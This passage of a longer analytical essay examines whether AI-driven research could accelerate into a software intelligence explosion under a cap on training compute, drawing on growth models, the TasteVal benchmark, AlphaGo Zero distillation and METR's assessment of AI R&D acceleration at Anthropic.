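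Even the single known ratio of experiment to training compute is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. This ratio is nine to one, while the press report's is one to three. The two sources may define training differently, since the Epoch AI estimate counts any run that didn't directly produce a public model as an experiment.

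The other figures involve guesswork too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The analysis also treats all labour as equally good, so it can't show what happens when researchers become more capable.

Neither model is clearly right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate so drastically. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the matter by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make this cheaper. Laboratories could also ask their managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the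 compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

An intermediate possibility is that compute holds research back considerably without ever stopping it from getting faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) assumes that σ is 1, so there is no ceiling, but gives compute about two-thirds of the weight. Doubling the labour then raises the pace of research by only 26%, and a thousand times as much labour raises it tenfold.

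### What a training cap does to experiments

If the estimate that OpenAI spends 90% of this compute on experiments and the rest on final training runs is typical, a cap on training would free few chips for experiments at first. Even a laboratory that stopped final training runs altogether and gave all of their compute to experiments would have only a ninth more for experiments. The benefit would grow later, as the laboratory bought chips that it would otherwise have used for larger training runs.

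A cap could have a much larger effect on the size of experiments. At a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an experiment at 1% of full scale takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the same round numbers as before, that is about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7 million. If the cap on run size stays fixed, a 1% experiment would need no more compute next year than it does now, whereas without a cap it would need five times as much, because the largest training runs would be five times bigger.

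Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 of these experiments this year and its experiment compute triples annually:

| Training runs | This year | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow fivefold a year, with no cap | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| Grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | 100 | about 190 | about 680 |
| Stay the same size | 100 | 300 | 2,700 |

If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, a cap on training compute relieves it. Without a cap, the laboratory in this example could run almost four-fifths fewer near-frontier experiments after three years. With a fixed cap, it could run 27 times as many as at the start, enough to use 27 times as much research labour even if it needed labour and experiments in fixed proportion.

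A fixed cap on the size of training runs affects one of the main arguments against a software-driven explosion, because it stops frontier runs from growing. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they think it is unclear whether experiments do.

This relief depends on the laboratory continuing to buy chips. If its total compute also stayed constant, it could still run only 100 near-frontier experiments a year, and extra labour would soon be wasted if σ were close to zero. Even with more chips, the laboratory cannot use some ideas or test them at full scale, because they work only in training runs larger than the cap.

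The history of AI research gives some reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are so essential. Forethought points out that the top row of the table roughly describes the past ten years, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down, presumably because laboratories learned enough from smaller tests.

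Better algorithms might also ease the shortage. F(K, L) describes what a laboratory gets from its inputs at one moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* criticises the debate for relying on this description, because ideas accumulate and make the same chips more productive. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given capability. But if each test has to use 1% of the compute of the laboratory's largest run, it still takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and better algorithms don't increase the number of tests the laboratory can run.

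### Whether better thinking saves experiments

Better researchers can get by with fewer experiments, for instance by choosing more promising ideas or stopping a run as soon as it is clearly failing. This ability is usually called taste. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* considers the extreme case, in which a researcher has enough taste to infer the next design from past experiments without running new ones. If each improvement in taste also made the next one quicker, improving taste alone could lead to explosive progress.

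TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results after someone has chosen a problem. Its eight tasks include selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

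Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly between tasks.

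In the production function, a taste multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much experiment compute. Taste therefore raises the ceiling by the same factor, while extra labour only moves a laboratory closer to it. This holds even if the laboratory needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportion.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the best models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If frontier research followed the same trend, the ceiling would rise sixteenfold in a year. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead. The best models now match an expert's result much sooner, but don't go far beyond it in the remaining time.

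A capped laboratory couldn't rely on the three-month trend either, because that trend comes from a succession of new models. The multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in general capability on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. If a cap halved that rate, each doubling would take about eight months.

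### What more inference added

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model shows better taste when it thinks for longer. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest effort level, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its highest. They then made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised its multiplier by a further 38% and total costs by 53%. The model began to write numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for cancelling an experiment, and search the literature much more widely.

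The gain from that last step is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. The point estimate equals about 1.4 months of progress along the recent trend. This is direct evidence that inference can partly make up for scarce experiments, but the increase in spending was far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold increases a laboratory might try.

Thinking can replace an experiment entirely only if the researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the results that came before each one, and asked them to predict its score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by around October 2030. For now, a laboratory would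 still have to run most of the experiments whose results matter.

### Tests on one chip and research at the frontier

The experiments in TasteVal are very small. Forty H100-hours is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a training run at the cap. The results support the view that good thinking saves compute, but at this scale they can't show whether a laboratory could do without near-frontier tests. A model might be excellent at improving small systems and still be unable to tell which improvements will work in large ones. But if automated researchers learned to extrapolate better than people do, x in the second model would rise, and the same chips would provide more useful tests.

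Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with clear scores that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When they withheld the scoring method in a variation on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but the lower figure may be closer to the situation in a laboratory, where researchers often have to work out their own measure of success.

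Models also had trouble telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. At frontier scale, following up a false improvement could waste millions of dollars of compute.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this may not put the models at a disadvantage, but progress could slow once the useful combinations run out.

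TasteVal does not cover the choice of what to work on, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as human research communities at anticipating broad directions, but much worse on concrete approaches. The test is imperfect because a good proposal might be one that nobody else thought of.

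In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them, then had a separate agent attempt every one. The models' first choices turned out to be the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would have. But Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiment the model had written down first.

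## How research gains return to the models when training runs cannot grow

A discovery speeds up AI research only once it improves the models that do the research. Without a cap, a laboratory would usually build its latest discoveries into a larger training run. Under a cap, it can train a better model within the limit, run its existing models more efficiently, or train a model to do with little inference compute what it can already do with a lot. An intelligence explosion also requires gains large enough that each improvement takes less time than the one before.

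### Getting more from a run of permitted size

Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, a training run at the cap produces a model that used to need twice as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. Estimates of the yearly gain across the whole training process, including post-training, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold.

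The same paper gives figures for converting this into capability. A tenfold increase in training compute has raised scores on Epoch AI's index by about 15 points. If better algorithms raise scores as much as the equivalent increase in compute, tripling A each year would add about 7 points a year for models trained at a fixed size cap. Frontier scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the cap would roughly halve the pace if research continued as before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software.

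Research gains could also return to the models through better training data. Ord suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a laboratory could have an expensive reasoning model write proofs and programs, then add the best correct ones to the pre-training data. The laboratory could also have the model grade every document it already holds and discard the worst. Either would improve the next training run without enlarging it. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time gain, but think AI could keep helping to produce new post-training data.

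### Making inference cheaper or better used

A laboratory can adopt faster code for running its models, or a better way of dividing work among agents, without training anything, so the AI systems doing its research benefit the same day. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model. A single technique often improved performance in its own domain as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times.

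Cunningham and colleagues model a second feedback loop, in which better models find ways to make inference cheaper, and cheaper inference allows more research on both training and inference. The strength of this loop adds to that of the training loop, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. For example, a training loop with a strength of 0.7 is too weak alone, but an inference loop of 0.4 brings the total to 1.1.

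Some of these gains run out quickly. If serving code already runs at half of a chip's peak speed, no rewrite can more than double its speed. If a job splits its compute evenly between two processes, eliminating the compute for one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test by the evaluator METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that the inference loop is weak at present, though the test covered only one task and the agents' curve comes from a single run.

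### AlphaGo Zero

Distillation is the most direct way to use heavy inference. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Ord uses it to explain how distillation might work for language models.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a board position and estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move, and who would win. The network could play on its own by picking the move it rated highest, but it played much better with a search program that called it thousands of times per move to explore possible continuations.

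In each round of training, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other using search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winners of the games. The trained network played better without search, so in the next round it also played better with search. AI researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference compute to beat the model's unaided performance, and distillation means training the model to match the result.

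After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

Without search, the final network had an Elo rating of only 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Search added 2,130 points, a gap at which the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Even in this very successful case, much of the playing strength still came from search, which required extra inference on every move.

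### One round with a language model

A laboratory could try something similar with a reasoning model:

1. **Amplify.** The model makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 hard problems, with 100,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt.
2. **Filter.** The laboratory checks the attempts and keeps one short, correct solution for each problem the model solved, say 60,000 of them.
3. **Train.** It trains the model on those solutions without the long reasoning, so that the model learns to reach such answers in fewer tokens.
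4. **Repeat.** It gives the improved model harder problems.

Suppose the improved model needs one attempt of 10,000 tokens where the old one needed ten attempts of 100,000 tokens each. The laboratory can then do a hundred times as much of this work with the same chips. It can also spend as much inference as before on problems that were previously out of reach. Because it keeps improving the same model, it doesn't have to wait months for a new pre-training run.

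Nearly all the compute goes into the first step, generating the attempts. For a model with 10¹² parameters, this takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each solution is 2,000 tokens long, training on all of them takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less.

### Where the loop breaks

In Go, the rules determine the winner, so the training signal is always right. Research seldom provides such a reliable signal. In the earlier example, the check let through 5% of wrong answers, and five out of six accepted solutions were wrong. A model trained on those solutions would learn the mistakes and, in the next round, be better at producing mistakes that pass the check.

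For work without a clear right answer, Ord suggests having a model write many essays, edit them several times and keep only the most original and insightful. But if another copy of the model grades them, it may well have the same blind spots as the writer. Ord thinks the process might work for mathematics and coding but not in every field. That could still give a laboratory excellent programmers, though perhaps not researchers who are good at choosing what to study.

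Model size is another limit. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can't compress every long chain of reasoning into a short one. Ord mentions that each new round might need many more parameters. Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with 10¹² parameters can train on about 8 × 10¹³ tokens, but one with ten times the parameters can train on only a tenth as many. The larger model also takes more compute to run, which offsets part of the compute saved by shorter reasoning.

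The cap may count the compute for the attempts as well as the compute for updating the model's parameters. If it does, a model whose pre-training used the whole allowance has nothing left for distillation. A laboratory that reserved half its allowance could run about 125 rounds of the kind described above, or just one if each attempt took 10 million tokens instead of 100,000. If the cap counted only the parameter updates, the same half would cover about 350,000 rounds, so the cap would not limit distillation in practice.

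### The condition for acceleration

Whichever way the gains come back, progress accelerates only if they outrun the growing difficulty of finding more. Most models of this start from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and in its simplest form the equation is

growth rate of A = k × F^λ ÷ A^β

F is the research effort the laboratory gets from its labour and experiments, λ allows for duplicated effort, and k is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β.

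Let a be labour's share in research output, so that F = K^(1−a) × L^a, where K is experiment compute and L is labour. This is the case in which the elasticity of substitution is 1, so scarce experiments slow research without putting a ceiling on it. Suppose AI does all the labour and the number of chips is fixed. K then stays the same, and L grows in proportion to A because more efficient models can run as more copies. The equation becomes

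growth rate of A = constant × A^(λa − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λa is greater than β, which is the same as a × r > 1.

If a is 0.55, each doubling of A comes faster than the last only if r exceeds 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. When A doubles, the laboratory has twice as many AI researchers but, with the same experiment compute, produces only 46% more research. If r is 1.4, the next doubling requires 64% more research than the last, so it takes 12% longer. If r is 3, it requires 26% more research, so it takes 14% less time.

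The table gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before, assuming no duplicated effort. Numbers below 1 mean progress is accelerating.

| r | a = 1 (experiments don't matter) | a = 0.55 | a = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.62 | 1.89 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| r needed to accelerate | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |

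A capped laboratory can do better than this because it can keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. A size cap prevents the laboratory from spending that revenue on bigger training runs, but it can still buy chips for experiments and inference.

### Better researchers as well as more of them

In the model so far, a higher A only adds copies of the AI researcher. Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and is therefore something of a lower bound. A laboratory could also use better training methods to make each copy more capable.

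Suppose effective labour grows as A^(1+q), where the 1 stands for more copies and q for better ones. The condition for acceleration becomes a × (1 + q) × r > 1. If a is 0.55, the required r falls from 1.8 when q is 0 to 1.2 when q is 0.5, and to 0.9 when q is 1.

Figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper imply a q between about 1 and 2, meaning that one copy of a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth about two to four copies of the old one. But the figures combine a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference with a separate study of different tasks and models. The estimate would be too low if two copies of a mediocre researcher could never find what one excellent researcher would, and it may be too high for routine coding.

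### What a high thinking cost changes

If each piece of research takes a thousand times the normal inference, the laboratory gets a thousandth of the labour from its chips. This makes the constant in the growth equation smaller but doesn't change the exponent on A or the condition for acceleration. Ord shows more generally that multiplying the growth equation by a constant doesn't change the type of growth.

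A cut in labour can still change the dates greatly. If a is 0.55, a thousandfold cut slows research by a factor of about 45. Suppose r is 2, so that each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last, and the first takes a month. The equation then reaches its theoretical infinity in about two and a half years. With the thousandfold cut, the first doubling takes 45 months and the equation reaches infinity in about 110 years.

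The delay would be much shorter in practice because human researchers would keep improving efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Eth and Davidson estimate, the gains would offset a thousandfold cost in about five years.

The problem is more serious if the inference needed per research question keeps rising. If it doubles with each tenfold rise in A, beyond the growing difficulty that r already covers, effective labour grows only as A^0.7. With a at 0.55, acceleration then requires an r of 2.6.

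### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the work on them has grown. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | r | a × r, if a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.9 |
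| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 2.2 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is their own rough calculation, which they warn readers to treat with particular caution. It compares the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

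They then raise r to between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out new capabilities and techniques applied after training. Next they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because with fixed hardware researchers can't keep running more and bigger experiments. The lower range already accounts for scarce compute, so its threshold is 1, not 1.8. Multiplying the higher range by 0.55 gives nearly the same range, 0.55 to 2.2. Either way, 1 falls well inside it.

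Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, use the number of published papers to represent research effort. When they used OpenAI's growth in staff and compute instead, r came out slightly below 1. Since they give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, a is only a third, and even an r of 1.9 is far short of the 3 needed for acceleration. Chan and colleagues get their tenfold acceleration within a year and a half from the same estimates because they assume that no other bottleneck emerges. With a at 0.55, even an r of 1.9 would make each doubling less than 2% shorter than the last.

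The data are poor on both sides of the ratio. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took from computer vision. Company figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. For the results, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant. All the estimates come from periods when the workforce grew gradually, whereas an explosion would multiply it many times within a few years.

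Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much research productivity rises with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index. They calculate that acceleration requires a rise of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Over 16 points, that uplift works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true rise per point is probably below 9%.

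But 9% is an average over a period in which the models became much more useful. If the uplift had been only 1.3-fold after the first eight points, each of the last eight would have added 15%, which is right at the threshold.

### Whether better algorithms need bigger runs

Estimates of r also assume that research produced the measured progress. Some of that progress may have come from larger training runs, which a cap would rule out.

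*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible by training small models with and without the best-known ones. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. The total stayed below 100-fold even after including published estimates for changes the paper hadn't tested.

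Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in larger runs, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

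They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A laboratory might also miss a valuable idea whose advantage appears only in runs larger than the cap. Josephson (2025) similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

How much a laboratory gains from research depends heavily on the level of the cap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a laboratory that could never train with more than 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from the discoveries of 2012 to 2023, while one limited to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have gained 3,360-fold. A cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is tens of thousands of times higher still, so it would leave room for many ideas that need scale.

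The evidence has large gaps. The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are extrapolations across about six orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data, and their analysis stops before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also provides contrary evidence. When its statistical model allowed the benefits of scale to change over time, the effect was negligible. But that model looked for gradual change across hundreds of published systems, so it might miss a single jump such as the arrival of the Transformer.

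Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs. In their extreme example of what this could mean under a cap, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add no capability until T grows. In a milder case, if half of the measured progress came from growing scale, a fixed size cap would reduce an r of 1.4 to 0.7. With a at 0.55, a × r would fall from 0.77 to 0.39.

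But they also suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory that expected its runs to stay the same size would look for methods that get more out of runs of that size, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. The leading laboratories have had much less reason to try, because they could always train a bigger model.

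## What has been observed inside laboratories and in tests of AI researchers

Outsiders rarely see how much a leading laboratory gains from its own models. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine these gains, and METR concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's progress considerably. Models have done much less well when they have to carry out a whole research project alone.

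### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Its conclusions are in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes them in detail.

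METR estimates that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The figure depends on the method:

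| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |

METR has two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models.

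Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise didn't change. Including the newer, unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A single jump would be much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than a lasting increase in pace.

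METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters for a cap because it means Anthropic found a way to speed up that did not depend on enlarging its training runs faster than before.

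METR mostly measured people getting more done with AI, and did not find an automated laboratory. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

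Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That could be the most important finding in the assessment, but nobody outside the two organisations involved can check the reasoning. METR notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to read it.

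METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning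 threshold. These findings all rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a three-step estimate that the researchers' speedup is about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

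1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Capability depends on both methods and training compute. Suppose each used to add 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, or 1.4 together. Doubling the pace means adding 2.8. Training compute still adds 0.7, so better methods have to add 2.1, three times as much as before. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
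2. **From better methods to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If experiment compute stays on its old path, research output grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months, the laboratory needs even more labour to keep up the same pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

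The last step is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose efficiency normally doubles every six months and r, the return to research effort, is 1.4, Eth and Davidson's figure for image recognition. After six months of improving methods twice as fast, a laboratory needs about 11 times the usual labour to continue, which is close to Cotra's answer. If it improves them three times as fast, it needs about 65 times the usual labour. A 65-fold increase is hard to believe, so if methods have been improving that quickly, either r must be higher or something besides labour must have contributed.

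A tenfold uplift is a stronger claim than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work, as described earlier. Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the reading, thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for a fourfold uplift, which is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who worked four times as fast without them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Claude was that helpful.

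Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which fits her estimate. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools are far better now, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, so the staff are unlikely to be mistaking a slowdown for a speedup. They could well be overestimating the speedup by a large amount, though.

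### Whether more experiments explain the acceleration

Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its earlier rate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks it probably grew faster. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the laboratory has a strong reason to buy them more chips.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

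(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

"R&D compute" here means experiment compute, the compute used to test ideas. If AI doubles what the researchers can do and Anthropic doubles their experiment compute to match, progress doubles, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Applying the same split to that 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other factors.

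This would also greatly reduce Cotra's estimate of researcher uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes a 7.4-fold uplift with no extra experiment compute, or a threefold uplift if experiment compute rises in step with labour. Allowing for harder discoveries would raise both numbers.

Final training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips, so METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written account of Tadepalli's post, adds that METR's only other statement on the subject was that it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can buy more. Some of the staff METR interviewed described trying many more ideas at once, and one said that ideas and compute were the only remaining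 bottlenecks.

Tadepalli's split depends on several assumptions, which Barlark sets out:

- **Each extra unit of compute costs the same.** In reality, Anthropic might have to pay more for chips at short notice or take them away from customers. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.
- **Anthropic adjusts quickly.** An 80% share would also be possible if the company had made less than a third of the ideal increase in experiment compute after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that decides constantly how to divide up its chips.
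- **Labour and compute have similar weights.** A much higher weight on labour would favour METR's figure. Against this, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend more on R&D compute than on staff.

Experiment compute must also have grown faster after October 2025 than before to explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but if spending on experiments grew at that rate in both periods, it would not explain one. Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and a figure for its actual experiment compute would be much better evidence.

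METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share of the acceleration. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra experiments. AI could then be responsible for 80% of the acceleration in METR's sense and 44% in Tadepalli's. A cap on training runs would leave both sources of progress in place as long as the experiments stayed below the size limit. But on Tadepalli's account, a laboratory would have to keep buying chips for experiments, as well as spending on inference, to get the full benefit.

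### An estimate from the amount of code

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up the other half. In the simplest model, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

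The estimated uplift barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. It is 2.75 if researchers need both in fairly fixed amounts, and 2.91 if code is a good substitute. In the first case, researchers spend most of the time they save on other work, so coding falls to 17% of their working day, and code output rises eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. In the second case, they spend 83% of their time on coding, and each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive for the same rise in output.

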